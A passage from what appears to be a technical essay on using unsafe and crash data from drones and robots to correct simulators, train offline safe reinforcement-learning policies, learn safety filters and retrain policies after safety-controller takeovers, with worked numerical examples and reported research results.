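These numbers are illustrative, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not test the effect of removing hard turns, but real data from a later racing drone show the same pattern. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that Delft University of Technology used to beat other AI teams and three human champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It reached 28 m/s. The team added a drag term that grows with the square of the speed because of data from fast flights. With their fitted coefficient, this term slows the drone by about 0.1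 m/s² when it moves forward at 5 m/s and by 2.6 m/s² at 25 m/s, so a log of slow flights would contain almost no trace of it.

This is a strong argument for keeping dangerous flying in the data used to fit a simulator. The policy doesn't need the log to learn that crashing is bad, because the simulator penalizes crashes and the policy can crash there thousands of times. Deleting failures does more damage when a policy estimates the value of actions directly from the logs, as the next section explains.

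A drone's margin for such errors depends partly on its training. The Abu Dhabi gates had openings 1.5 m wide, so a drone aimed at the centre had 0.75 m on either side, minus half its own width. In simulation, Bahnam and colleagues counted any pass too far from the centre as a crash, and for one of their fastest policies the limit was 22.5 cm in each direction. A policy that learns to stay within that limit can be another 15 cm off in reality and still get through.

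### Crash data that makes the simulator worse

The case for keeping unsafe flights assumes that the log accurately records a vehicle in free flight, which is often no longer true in a crash. A drone that hits a gate at 15 metres per second and stops within a twentieth of a second decelerates at 300 m/s². If an engineer fits the acceleration model to that moment, the corrected simulator will apply a collision force to drones that pass nearby at a similar speed without hitting anything. Data recorded after the impact may also describe a drone with a bent propeller. It is therefore sensible to cut the log at the first contact and keep the seconds before it, which may contain the hard turn most useful for correcting the simulator.

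A walking robot touches the ground all the time, so its engineers cannot cut out every contact. *QuadVerse* (2026) deals with this in order. The team first calibrates how the simulated terrain responds to the robot's feet, then uses about ten minutes of real walking to fit a correction for the motors. This keeps errors in the contact model from ending up in the motor correction. The simulator also limits the size of the correction:

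simulated action = policy's action + clip(correction, −δ, δ)

so a badly fitted value can shift an action by no more than δ.

Sensors can fail well before an impact. The accelerometer on the Abu Dhabi drone could measure up to 16 g. The policy produced thrusts of up to 7 g, but vibration and noise pushed the readings past the limit. The sensor then returned values that were sometimes wildly wrong, the position estimate diverged and the drone crashed. This happened mostly in a fast turn after the first gate and in the split-S, a half-loop down from one gate through another below it. These manoeuvres were also the most valuable for correcting the simulator.

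One false reading can greatly distort a model that averages five samples. If four samples have the correct error of 1.5 m/s² and a saturated sensor makes the fifth 30 m/s², the average is 7.2 m/s². Over half a second, this raises the predicted displacement from 0.19 m to 0.90 m. Leaving the turn out of the data would have caused a smaller error than including the false sample.

Bahnam and colleagues added a check during flight that replaced the measured acceleration with the predicted one whenever the two differed by more than 22 m/s². One of their policies had completed two of four flights without the check and completed all three with it, though these are very small numbers. The team also applied the method to the logs of the failed flights. The repaired position estimate correctly showed the drone heading into the gate, so the crash logs were usable once the false readings had been identified.

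The same threshold would be too loose for fitting a simulator. A false residual of 15 m/s² would pass, and even averaged with four correct samples it would give a displacement of more than half a metre. A stricter threshold could reject large differences between measurement and prediction that are real simulator errors, which the engineer wants to find. Bahnam and colleagues used camera images to distinguish these errors from false residuals. If the estimated position is right, the gates should appear in the image at the positions predicted from the track map.

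The camera had faults too. In ten recorded flights, electrical interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images, mainly under high acceleration. Crashes also bent the flexible camera mount. An error of 2 degrees in the camera's angle puts a gate 10 m away about 35 cm out of place, so the team could not rely on the old calibration after a crash. They recalibrated by flying one of their more cautious policies around the track, then searching for the camera angles that best aligned the mapped gates with the gates in the new images. In one test on real flight data, 40 search steps brought the angles to within about a degree of those from a standard calibration tool. The log of a safe flight was the right one to use here because it showed the drone as it was after the repair.

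Even motion-capture data needs checking. The recordings published with Swift have missing frames, which Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) had to allow for when they calculated speeds in *On Your Own*.

### Away from the recorded flights

Nearest-neighbour regression averages the recorded errors of the five nearest samples, however far away they are. Its prediction can therefore never exceed the largest recorded error, and its output does not show when the simulated drone has left the conditions covered by the flight logs. A Gaussian process handles this better because, far from the data, it normally returns to its starting assumptions and gives a wide range of possible errors. But that range is only as reliable as the assumptions, and a Gaussian process cannot predict an effect that no flight recorded.

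Kaufmann and colleagues fitted their models to the track on which Swift would race, and note that the errors depend on the environment, vehicle, track and sensors. The small change after a second round of training doesn't show that the correction would work on another track. Swift's perception system also relied on the surroundings looking as they had in training. In a commentary reported in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon, later a member of the winning Abu Dhabi team, listed wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other drones among the problems still to solve.

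A small error also grows over a long simulation. A constant acceleration error of 0.3 m/s² puts the position off by 4 cm after half a second and 60 cm after two seconds, and by then the simulated drone may be in a state where the correction no longer applies. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* limits this by restarting its simulated flights from the latest real position and speed. Swift's training similarly began each simulated run at a random gate, close to a state the drone had already been in when passing that gate.

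Another option is to keep the policy away from conditions the simulator gets wrong. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, fitted their simulator to three flights of a small aeroplane. They did not model what happens after a stall, when the wings lose much of their lift. Instead, they penalised the policy once the angle between the wing and the airflow reached a warning level, well before the simulated aircraft would stall. This makes stalls less likely but leaves the policy unprepared if a gust causes one anyway.

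### Randomising the simulator instead

Domain randomisation, which the Have Remy team used for its missile-evasion agents, means training across many versions of the simulator instead of measuring its errors. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) tested how much variation helps. They estimated the parameters of two racing drones from manual flights, then multiplied each parameter by a random factor. At a setting of 10%, for example, the factor lay between 0.9 and 1.1.

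The table gives the results for the smaller drone, averaged over three 12-second flights on a battery that was full for the first flight and nearly empty by the third. The gap is the difference between simulated and real reward, called G(π) in the first section.

| Randomisation | Reward in simulator | Reward in flight | Gap | Gates passed in flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81 | 8 | 73 | 5 to 7 |
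| 10% | 78 | 60 | 18 | 38 or 39 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 14 | 35 or 36 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 7 | 37 |
| Wide enough for both drones | 70 | 49 | 21 | 31 |

The policy trained without randomisation was the best in the simulator and failed almost immediately in flight. Among the policies fitted to this drone, more randomisation narrowed the gap between simulated and real performance but made the policy slower, so the policy with the smallest gap was not the best one to fly. Three flights per setting are enough to show that the policy trained without randomisation fails, but not to rank the others. Motion capture supplied the drone's position throughout, so the experiment did not test perception errors.

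*How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) reports a milder version of the same trade-off on another small drone. With little or no randomisation, the drone still flew level but was less accurate, particularly in height. With too much, it performed considerably worse. The paper recommends varying mass, inertia and motor strength by 10 to 20%, although the reward was not adjusted for each setting.

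In Abu Dhabi, Bahnam and colleagues mostly randomised parameters by 40 to 50%. On their fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the model by more than 30%, and the drone kept flying. This success suggests that the failure of domain randomisation in Swift's simulated tests is not a general result. The outcome probably depends on which parameters the engineers vary and by how much.

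Randomisation still requires flight logs. Both Delft teams used logs to find the central values, and the Abu Dhabi team had learned from fast flights which drag terms were missing from the equations. Unsafe flights are also useful for deciding how wide the variation needs to be, because an engineer who looked only at gentle flights might conclude that 10% was enough.

The Abu Dhabi results also show that a simulator with randomised physics can predict lap times closely but underestimate crash rates. The fastest policy finished 94 of 100 simulated flights but only one of four real ones. The most reliable finished all 100 in simulation and 38 of 43 in reality. Bahnam and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the camera-based position estimate, which their simulator did not model accurately. Hardware faults also caused some of the crashes, and four flights are too few to estimate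 a crash rate reliably. Swift's Gaussian processes did represent errors in the position estimate, but fitting them required motion capture, which the Abu Dhabi organisers banned.

Bosello and colleagues also did without motion capture at one of their two tracks. They retrained the gate detector on flight images, starting from 80 frames labelled by hand, and used a conventional algorithm for control. Their drone's best lap there took 5.60 seconds, against 5.04 for the human pilot, who won the head-to-head race. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the accelerometer because it tends to saturate. It varies the vehicle's parameters and the camera angle in simulation and trains a network to estimate them during flight. The network's weights stay fixed, but its estimate of the top motor speed falls as the battery drains, and the drone adjusts its path accordingly.

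## Learning a policy directly from logs that contain unsafe flying

Swift's policy could learn in simulation that crashing is bad, but a policy trained with offline reinforcement learning can learn this only from the log. Deleting the dangerous flights from the log can therefore make the next version much more dangerous.

Take an invented log of 100 turns, all begun at about the same speed and height. The old controller flew 90 shallow turns, which earned a reward of 1 each, and 10 steep ones. A steep turn saves time, so the 4 that succeeded earned 3 each. The other 6 exceeded the aircraft's load limit and earned −10 each. The average for a steep turn is

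(4 × 3 + 6 × (−10)) / 10 = −4.8

A method that picks the action with the highest average reward will choose shallow turns. If an engineer deletes the six failures, the average reward for a steep turn rises to 3, and the same method will choose steep turns every time. If steep turns in the real aircraft still fail 60% of the time, the new controller will exceed the load limit in 60 of every 100 turns, whereas the old one did so in 6.

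The deletion has the opposite effect on behaviour cloning, because cloning copies the proportions in the log. Trained on all 100 turns, the cloned policy flies a steep turn 10% of the time and breaks the limit 6 times per 100 turns. After the deletion, 4 of the remaining 94 turns are steep, so a policy trained on them breaks the limit about 2.6 times per 100.

Many offline methods fall between these two. Advantage-weighted regression is a form of cloning that gives each logged action a weight:

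weight = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ)

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the estimated value of the state, and the constant τ sets how strongly the weights favour good actions. With τ = 1 and the full log, a steep turn has 0.003 times the weight of a shallow one. After the deletion, it has 7.4 times the weight, and the policy flies a steep turn about a quarter of the time.

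| Training method | Violations per 100 turns, full log | Violations per 100 turns, failures deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 6 | 2.6 |
| Advantage-weighted regression, τ = 1 | 0.02 | 15 |
| Always the highest-valued action | 0 | 60 |

If one failure had remained in this example, the shallow turn would have stayed ahead, because the steep turn's four successes and one failure average 0.4. A team can therefore delete some failures without reversing the ranking, as long as enough of each kind remain. Deletion also removes information about when the steep turn fails. If all six failures happened at the top of the speed range, a policy trained on them could learn to fly steep turns only at lower speeds.

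### How value estimates spread through the log

In the example, the reward arrives at once. In flight, it may come seconds later, so value learning has to carry a bad result backwards through the log. A basic version, called Q-learning, works as follows:

1. Take a logged transition: state s, action a, reward r and next state s′.
2. Calculate a target from the reward and the best value available in the next state.
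3. Move the estimate for the logged action part of the way towards the target.
4. Repeat over the whole log many times, then fly the action with the highest estimate in each state.

```
target  = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (target − Q(s, a))
```

Here γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of each correction. On the first pass, a crash lowers the value of the last action before it. If no better action is available from that state, later passes lower the value of the action that led there. This continues back to the last state from which the controller could still have avoided the crash.

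The maximum is the weak point because it covers every action a′ that the vehicle could take, including those that the log barely contains, for which the neural network's value estimates are based on little or no data. Suppose that ten unlogged actions all have a true value of 0, and that the network's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 3.1 on average, because the maximum selects the action with the largest upward error.

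That error then enters the target for the previous step. If the maximum adds 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the excess can build up to 0.99 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 9.9. An offline learner cannot correct its estimate by trying the overrated action in flight and getting a poor result.

Estimates of danger err in the opposite direction. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, point out that searching all possible actions for the least dangerous one underestimates the danger, because this search, too, favours actions absent from the logs.

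### Staying close to the log and distrusting uncertain estimates

One remedy is to keep the calculation close to the logged actions. Implicit Q-learning, which several of the studies below use, replaces the maximum with a state value V(s′) that it learns only from actions in the log. It fits V with a lopsided error:

```
u     = Q(s, a) − V(s)
error = ω · u²         if u is positive
error = (1 − ω) · u²   if u is negative
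```

With ω at 0.7, an action better than V pulls V up more than twice as hard as one that is worse by the same amount pulls it down. As ω approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action. The calculation never requires estimating the value of an unlogged action.

The policy can stay close to the log as well. Keswani and colleagues train theirs to minimise

|a − â|² − λ · Q(s, â)

where a is the logged action and â is the new policy's. The first term pulls the policy towards the log, and the second rewards a higher estimated value. At the balance point, â differs from a by λ/2 times the slope of Q. If λ is 0.1 and Q never changes by more than 4 per unit of action, the target for the new action lies within 0.2 of the logged one. That bound holds for the targets used in training, not for every action that the finished policy produces.

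Keswani and colleagues prefer this to advantage-weighted regression, whose exponential weights magnify errors in the advantage estimates. With τ = 1, overestimating an action's advantage by 3 multiplies its weight by about 20, so a few overestimated transitions can dominate training. Engineers usually cap the weights, but then all actions above the cap get the same weight, even if some are better than others.

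The other remedy is to penalise high estimates where the log offers little support for them. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty during training:

penalty = τ · ln Σ exp(Q(s, v) / τ) − Q(s, a)

The sum runs over sampled actions v. With a small τ, the first term is close to the highest value among them, so the penalty is large when a sampled action has a much higher estimated value than the logged one. Training then lowers the sampled action's value. A simpler precaution is to train two value networks and use the lower reward estimate. Keswani and colleagues do this, and they use the higher of the two estimates for danger.

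A policy that stays close to the old controller's actions cannot improve on them much. If the log contains no successful recovery from some state, the policy has no example of one to learn from.

Neither remedy would reliably make up for the deletion from the log of 100 turns. The steep turn still appears four times, each with a reward of 3, so it counts as a logged action, and two networks trained on the log would probably agree about it. A heavy enough penalty might still favour the shallow turn because it is far more common, but no penalty can restore the missing evidence that steep turns break the load limit. These methods protect against actions that are missing from the log, but here only the bad results of the steep turns are missing.

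### Dropping or labelling unsafe episodes

Most research in this field keeps the safety cost separate from the reward instead of mixing them in one number. The usual aim is

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ κ

where κ is a cost budget. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built the standard test for such methods, DSRL. It contains more than 75,000 recorded runs from 38 simulated tasks, in which robots run, circle or navigate past hazards and cars drive through traffic. Two of the tasks use drones. The team recorded the runs with policies trained to different cost limits, so the logs deliberately contain both safe and unsafe behaviour.

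Their results directly compare several ways to use the unsafe runs. The table gives averages over selected tasks in each of three simulators. The reward is scaled so that 0 and 1 are roughly the worst and best recorded returns, and a cost above 1 is over budget.

| Use of the unsafe runs | Safety Gymnasium: reward, cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
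| Cloned along with the safe ones | 0.34, 2.30 | 0.57, 3.35 | 0.49, 2.09 |
| Dropped before cloning | 0.27, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.84 | 0.20, 1.20 |
| Kept, with total cost as a label | 0.48, 1.01 | 0.66, 1.08 | 0.34, 0.59 |
| Kept for value learning with a cost penalty | 0.41, 2.88 | 0.70, 3.70 | 0.51, 1.01 |

Dropping the unsafe runs made cloning much safer, as in the log of 100 turns, but it earned less reward. The labelled row is for the Constrained Decision Transformer, a network that learns to imitate every run but receives the run's total reward and cost as extra inputs. When using it, engineers set these inputs to a high reward and a low cost. It earned more reward than cloning from safe runs alone, but its cost was almost exactly at the limit in two of the simulators. A later section describes robots whose policies receive a similar label for each action.

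The last row shows BCQ-Lag, one of several methods that estimate values and penalise cost. These methods performed erratically. CPQ, for example, incurred 12.5 times the allowed cost on one navigation task, but in the driving simulator it kept its cost near zero and earned almost no reward. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated cost. A small bias in a reward estimate seldom changes which action looks best, but if the estimated cost is slightly too low, the penalty disappears and the policy takes risks.

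More recent methods have largely closed that gap on the benchmark. Keswani and colleagues tested their method, FOCAL, on 26 DSRL tasks with budgets of 5 or 10, and its average cost was within the limit on all of them. Of the seven other methods, only FISOR, which also estimates whether a safe way out remains, did the same. Cloning everything had average costs of 3 to 11 times the budget, depending on the simulator. On one drone task, which rewards circling inside a boundary, cloning earned a reward of 0.82 but incurred nearly 14 times the allowed cost, while FOCAL earned 0.54 with no recorded violations. On the other drone task, a speed task, FOCAL only equalled the reward of the Constrained Decision Transformer, which also stayed within the limit.

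FOCAL uses the same unsafe transition differently in different parts of training. It first estimates whether a state is feasible, meaning that some sequence of actions would avoid every later violation. The landing drone in the first section was in an infeasible state before it touched anything, because it no longer had room to stop. FOCAL then sorts the transitions:

- A safe action in a feasible state trains the policy to seek more reward.
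- A dangerous action in an infeasible state trains the policy to reduce the coming violation.
- A dangerous action in a feasible state trains the value estimates only, and the policy never imitates it.

FOCAL also does not train the policy on transitions with contradictory estimates. Under this scheme, the six failed turns would stay in the log and lower the value of steep turns, but the policy would not copy them.

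The benchmark calls a method safe if its average cost over 60 runs is within budget, so single runs can still exceed the budget. On one navigation task, the spread in cost between training runs was larger than FOCAL's average cost. On two other tasks, FOCAL stayed safe but earned a reward of about zero, no better than the worst run in the log.

### Reweighting single steps

Engineers could keep every run, including the unsafe ones, and give the dangerous steps less weight. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tested this on nine DSRL tasks with advantage-weighted regression. They gave the method the exact safety costs so that bad value estimates couldn't explain any failure. On two running robots with a safety cost budget of 20, the method still reached costs of up to 235 and 169. Plain cloning of the whole log produced costs of 106 and 175, and cloning only the safe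 runs produced 3 and 6.

Haroon and Fleming's explanation is that a robot takes many steps to avoid danger, and a method that strengthens some of those steps and weakens others can break up the manoeuvre. Cutting runs into pieces also worked badly. A policy cloned from short safe segments stayed within budget on 2 of 15 tasks, while one cloned from whole safe runs did so on 12. This is probably because the approach to a violation looks safe until shortly before the violation happens, so those segments stay in the data and teach the policy to make the same approach. Step-by-step methods did sometimes work, with 5 of 11 settings staying within budget on one of the navigation tasks.

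For behaviour cloning, engineers should therefore leave out the seconds before a crash, even though the same seconds help to correct a simulator.

Reweighting can also apply to whole runs. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a run less weight the further its total cost exceeds a reference level, and more weight if it earned a high reward while staying within that level. Runs above the level still contribute a little, which avoids a sharp cut-off between runs just below it and runs just above it.

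Haroon and Fleming's own method selects whole runs with little labelling. A network learns a safety score from comparisons of short clips, and 200 yes-or-no labels then test whether the highest-scoring runs are safe. If the selection passes, the method certifies that at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe, with at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate. It certified a selection on 4 of the 15 tasks and returned a cautious selection without a certificate on the other 11. The resulting policies stayed within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, as many as when every run was labelled.

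The certificate covers the training data, not the policy. On a swimming task, a policy cloned only from runs within the cost budget of 20 still had an average cost of 37. A likely cause is the build-up of small cloning errors described in the first section.

### Separate roles for crashes and successes

Crashes can do harm even in value learning if the policy also imitates them. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, trained a robot to reach a target without a map, using a laser scanner to detect obstacles. They compared several uses of its crash records in three simulated environments:

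| Training | Successes | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning, crashes dropped | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Implicit Q-learning, crashes dropped | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Implicit Q-learning, crashes mixed in | 80.8% | 14.8% |

Mixing in the crashes seems to have made the robot slightly worse, the opposite of the result with the log of 100 turns. The differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the ranking is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that implicit Q-learning extracts its policy by advantage-weighted regression, which never gives an action a weight of exactly zero. A run that ends in a crash contains many ordinary steps whose values are only slightly lower than normal, and the policy will copy these almost as strongly as the rest. In the turns example, the penalty was large and immediate, so the weight of a steep turn fell to 0.003.

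Dropping failures from the log is most harmful when the remaining data includes risky maneuvers that succeeded by luck, such as the four steep turns. If the demonstrator rarely took such risks, the remaining data contains less false evidence that they are safe.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the value networks on both successes and crashes but the policy only on successes. They report that this consistently reduced collisions without reducing the success rate, in simulation and on real robots. Applied to the 100 turns, the method would still train the policy on the four lucky steep turns, but the six failures would lower the estimated value of those turns so much that they would have little effect on the policy. The method relies on the value estimates to identify risky successes, because it sorts runs only by how they ended.

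*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) tested deletion more directly. Its method learns from pairs of short clips, in which someone has marked the better clip and whether each was safe. When the researchers removed every pair whose preferred clip was unsafe, including pairs in which both were unsafe, performance dropped sharply and the method no longer learned safe behaviour. Comparisons between two unsafe clips apparently still provide useful information.

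### Learning a safety filter from unsafe data

Unsafe logs can also train a separate filter that corrects the policy's commands. Guardrails, the filter tested on the X-62A, calculates its safety margin from a model of the aircraft. A neural control barrier function learns a comparable margin B from logged states, which should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In a simple form, the filter picks the command u that solves

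minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to dB/dt + k · B ≥ 0

where k is a positive constant. Far from danger, B is large and the vehicle may approach the limit quickly. As B nears zero, the permitted speed of approach shrinks, and at zero the vehicle may not get any closer.

The guarantee fails if B is wrong, and like any network, B can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) therefore borrows the penalty from conservative Q-learning. For each safe state in the log, the method samples random commands, predicts the resulting states with a learned model of the motion, and lowers B in those states. The filter then tends to avoid unfamiliar states as well as known dangers.

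The filter was tested in four simulated environments. In one, a robot had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal, using only an overhead camera image. The table gives the number of collisions in 50 runs of each combination, with the number of successful arrivals in brackets.

| Filter | Policy cloned from all runs | Policy cloned from safe runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% (98%) | 22% (92%) |
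| Trained on safe and unsafe states | 6% (68%) | 16% (78%) |
| The same, with the conservative penalty | 0% (86%) | 0% (94%) |
| Trained on safe runs only | 14% (96%) | 10% (98%) |

Dropping the unsafe runs reduced collisions from 36% to 22%, which is still far from safe. The conservative filter prevented all collisions for both policies, but zero collisions in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. It also reduced successful arrivals less than the ordinary filter did.

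The filter trained on safe runs alone treats any unfamiliar state as unsafe. It did moderately well here but failed on a simulated swimmer with a speed limit, where the average cost over five policies was 1.49 times the budget without a filter and 5.10 times the budget with this one. With the conservative filter, the average fell to 0.59 times the budget, though one of the five policies still exceeded it. These results support keeping labelled unsafe data but don't isolate its effect, because the safe-only filter also used a different test for unfamiliar states and was sensitive to its settings. Tabbara and Sibai didn't test their filter on a physical robot, and the learned function has no formal guarantee.

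### Wrong labels and tampered logs

Labelling unsafe episodes works only if the labels are right. In the log of 100 turns, suppose that a faulty load sensor causes five of the six failures to count as successes. The average for a steep turn becomes

(9 × 3 + 1 × (−10)) / 10 = 1.7

and value learning prefers it to the shallow turn. Had the engineer deleted those five failures instead, the average would have been 0.4 and the shallow turn would have stayed ahead. A mislabelled failure does more damage than a missing one because it removes evidence against the action and adds false evidence for it.

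A badly designed reward can have the same effect even when every sensor works. If a turn that exceeds the load limit earns 0 rather than a penalty, the ten steep turns average 1.2, so the policy will learn to choose them even from the full log.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on DSRL. They relabelled some high-cost runs as low-cost and raised their recorded rewards, creating false examples of fast and safe behaviour. Several methods performed worse, and CPQ lost much of its reward while its cost rose.

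A label can also correctly identify a flight as unsafe but mark the wrong moment. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) models annotators who mark the unsafe step up to 15 steps too early or too late, which is up to 0.3 seconds for a drone that logs 50 steps a second. A late label can mark the recovery as unsafe instead of the danger it was meant to end. Correctly timed labels also cause problems if they mark only the final collision. In a driving simulator, a cost estimate learned from such labels stayed near zero in states where the car was already dangerously close to other vehicles.

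When nobody can write down a safety cost, engineers can learn one from human judgements. *SafeMIL* (2025) uses a set of runs that people have marked as undesirable and a set without labels to learn a cost that is higher on average for the marked runs. Wrong labels can badly distort the learned cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) measured the distance between learned and true costs as the share of wrong labels rose. On a robot navigation task, the distance grew from 16.8 with clean labels to 36.8 with 10% wrong and 82.8 with 30% wrong. At 30%, the method was slightly worse than an older one that it had easily beaten on clean labels. On a highway driving task, where lanes and spacing define danger more clearly, the distance grew only from 5.9 to 9.4. These distances don't measure how often a policy trained on the learned cost would crash.

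Someone may also alter the logs on purpose. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that corrupted observations significantly reduce the performance of both implicit Q-learning, which tolerates some kinds of corruption well, and a variant designed to resist corruption. The data therefore still needs to be checked before training, even when the training method is robust, for example by comparing safety labels with the raw sensor readings.

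### Why old logs cannot approve a new policy

Before flying a retrained policy, engineers would like to estimate its performance from the flights they already have. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. A standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to logged flights that the new policy would have been likely to fly:

```
weight of a flight = product over its steps of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)
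estimated reward   = average of (weight × total reward) over all flights
```

Suppose the new policy always flies the steep turn. The old controller chose it 10% of the time, so each logged steep turn gets a weight of 10 and each shallow one a weight of 0. The estimate from the full log is −4.8, which is correct, but it is based on only ten turns. Six of those ten failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate between about 26% and 88%.

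Longer flights make this much worse. If a flight contains five such turns, the old controller would fly all five steeply in only one flight out of 100,000, so a log of a few hundred flights will almost certainly contain no such flight. Many frozen controllers also always give the same command for the same input, so π_old is zero for every other command and the weight is undefined.

Screening can corrupt evaluation in the same way that it corrupts training. Once the six failures are removed, the four remaining steep turns each get a weight of 94/4 = 23.5, and the estimated reward is 3. The policy gets the best available score even though it breaks the load limit in 60% of its turns. Engineers have to set aside any flights for evaluation before anyone filters the data.

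Engineers can instead score the new policy with a learned value function, but the policy may have chosen its actions because that function overrated them. Scoring with a second function, trained on separate flights, removes some of the random errors but provides no data on the outcomes of actions missing from both sets of flights. Schoellig and colleagues note that model-free reinforcement learning, which includes most of these offline methods, doesn't explicitly model its estimation errors, so a value estimate normally comes without a reliable margin of error.

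The benchmark studies avoid the problem by running each finished policy in the simulator that produced the logs, so their safety figures include no sim-to-real gap. An aircraft team has to use an imperfect simulator or fly the new policy under supervision. The team can still use old logs to decide where to start testing, by running the new policy on the logged states and finding where its commands differ most from the old controller's.

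## Retraining on safety takeovers and known failures

Engineers can fly a policy not yet shown to be safe if a safety controller takes over near a limit. The takeovers help with retraining because they mark situations that the policy handles badly. But as with the X-62A's safety trips, the logged outcome comes from the safety controller's command, not the one the policy proposed.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a safety system of this kind into a monitor that measures the danger, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that decides when and how the fallback applies. Most systems apply the fallback fully or not at all, but Guardrails blends the pilot's command with a backup.

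The rule for taking over can be simple. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a safety controller that brakes at 1.6 m/s². Its stopping distance at speed v is

v² / (2 × 1.6)

which is 0.20 m at top speed. The rover also has to stay 0.20 m away from obstacles, and another centimetre allows for gaps between its sensors. At top speed, the safety controller therefore takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle.

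### Crediting the wrong command

Suppose that the rover is travelling at 0.8 m/s, 0.45 m from an obstacle, and the policy proposes to hold that speed. A tenth of a second later the rover would be 0.37 m away, which is too close, so the safety controller brakes instead. Engineers could log this step in three ways:

| What the record contains | Command | State after 0.1 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed command, real outcome | Hold speed | 0.38 m away at 0.64 m/s |
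| Executed command, real outcome | Brake | 0.38 m away at 0.64 m/s |
| Proposed command, predicted outcome and a penalty | Hold speed | 0.37 m away at 0.80 m/s |

When the safety controller takes over, pairing the policy's proposed command with the real outcome creates a false record, in which holding speed slows the rover down. Suppose the rover earns 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point for each second it takes. After the takeover, it steers around the obstacle and arrives four seconds later, scoring 6. On another run, the policy slows down early and the rover takes five seconds, scoring 5. A value-learning program that attributes these outcomes to the proposed commands will rate holding speed above slowing down. If the next version of the policy runs without the safety controller, the rover will hold its speed and hit the obstacle about half a second later.

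Pairing the executed command with the real outcome gives a true record, which engineers need to correct a simulator, as with the Guardrails flights. But the log then contains no evidence against holding speed, much as it would if the failures were deleted from the log of 100 turns in the previous section. To supply that evidence, engineers have to predict what the rejected command would have done, or at least penalise that command.

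*Physical AI* distinguishes between takeovers that only get the robot out of danger and those that then complete the task, because a policy should learn different things from each. The rover's safety controller brakes to a stop, picks a safe heading at random and drives that way until the path is clear. This prevents collisions, but a policy that imitated it would keep stopping and turning in random directions.

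### Penalising the rejected command

Phan and colleagues tested what happens when rejected commands are missing from the training data. They trained policies to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a safety controller that replaced any command from which it could not guarantee a recovery. In one version, the policy learned from the replacement command and the run continued. In the other, the policy learned from its own command with a penalty, and the safety controller ended the run safely.

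After a million training steps, the team tested the policies from 1,000 starting positions without the safety controller. Policies trained on the replacements issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, on average about 15 steps into a 500-step test, while policies trained on their own penalised commands never did. Two different learning algorithms gave the same result, and so did replacing the rejected command with a random safe one.

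This is probably because a policy trained on replacements never received a low reward for an unsafe command. One of the algorithms, TRPO, assumes that the policy chose the actions it learns from, so the replacements may have harmed its training in a second way.

The Neural Simplex Architecture applies the penalty while the vehicle is running:

1. The policy controls the vehicle until it proposes an unrecoverable command.
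2. The safety controller takes over. The policy continues to propose commands in "shadow mode", without any effect on the vehicle.
3. At each step, the program simulates the proposed command for one step and stores the result with a reward, or with a large penalty if the command was unrecoverable.
4. The program updates the policy from its pool of stored samples.
5. Control returns to the policy when another takeover is unlikely in the next few steps. For the rover, this means that the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

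The network changes during operation and regains control within the same run, so this cycle is not purely offline. Safety depends on the safety controller and the switching rule, which stay the same. A team could instead collect the same samples in flight and retrain after landing.

Phan and colleagues found that keeping the samples from the policy's original training made retraining more stable and let it begin without waiting for enough new samples. Retraining also worked better when the program collected new samples at every step, rather than only during takeovers, and when it added small random changes to the shadow commands, because both gave more varied data. The team publishes no figures for these comparisons.

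The old samples may all have been gone by the end, though. The rover's pool held a million samples, and 10,000 runs of about 140 steps each produce roughly 1.4 million new ones, enough to replace the whole pool if the oldest samples were dropped first.

In those 10,000 runs, the safety controller took over 456 times and was in control for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update. The team then tested several versions of the policy alone from the same 1,000 starting positions:

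| Version of the policy | Would have needed a takeover | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After original training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |
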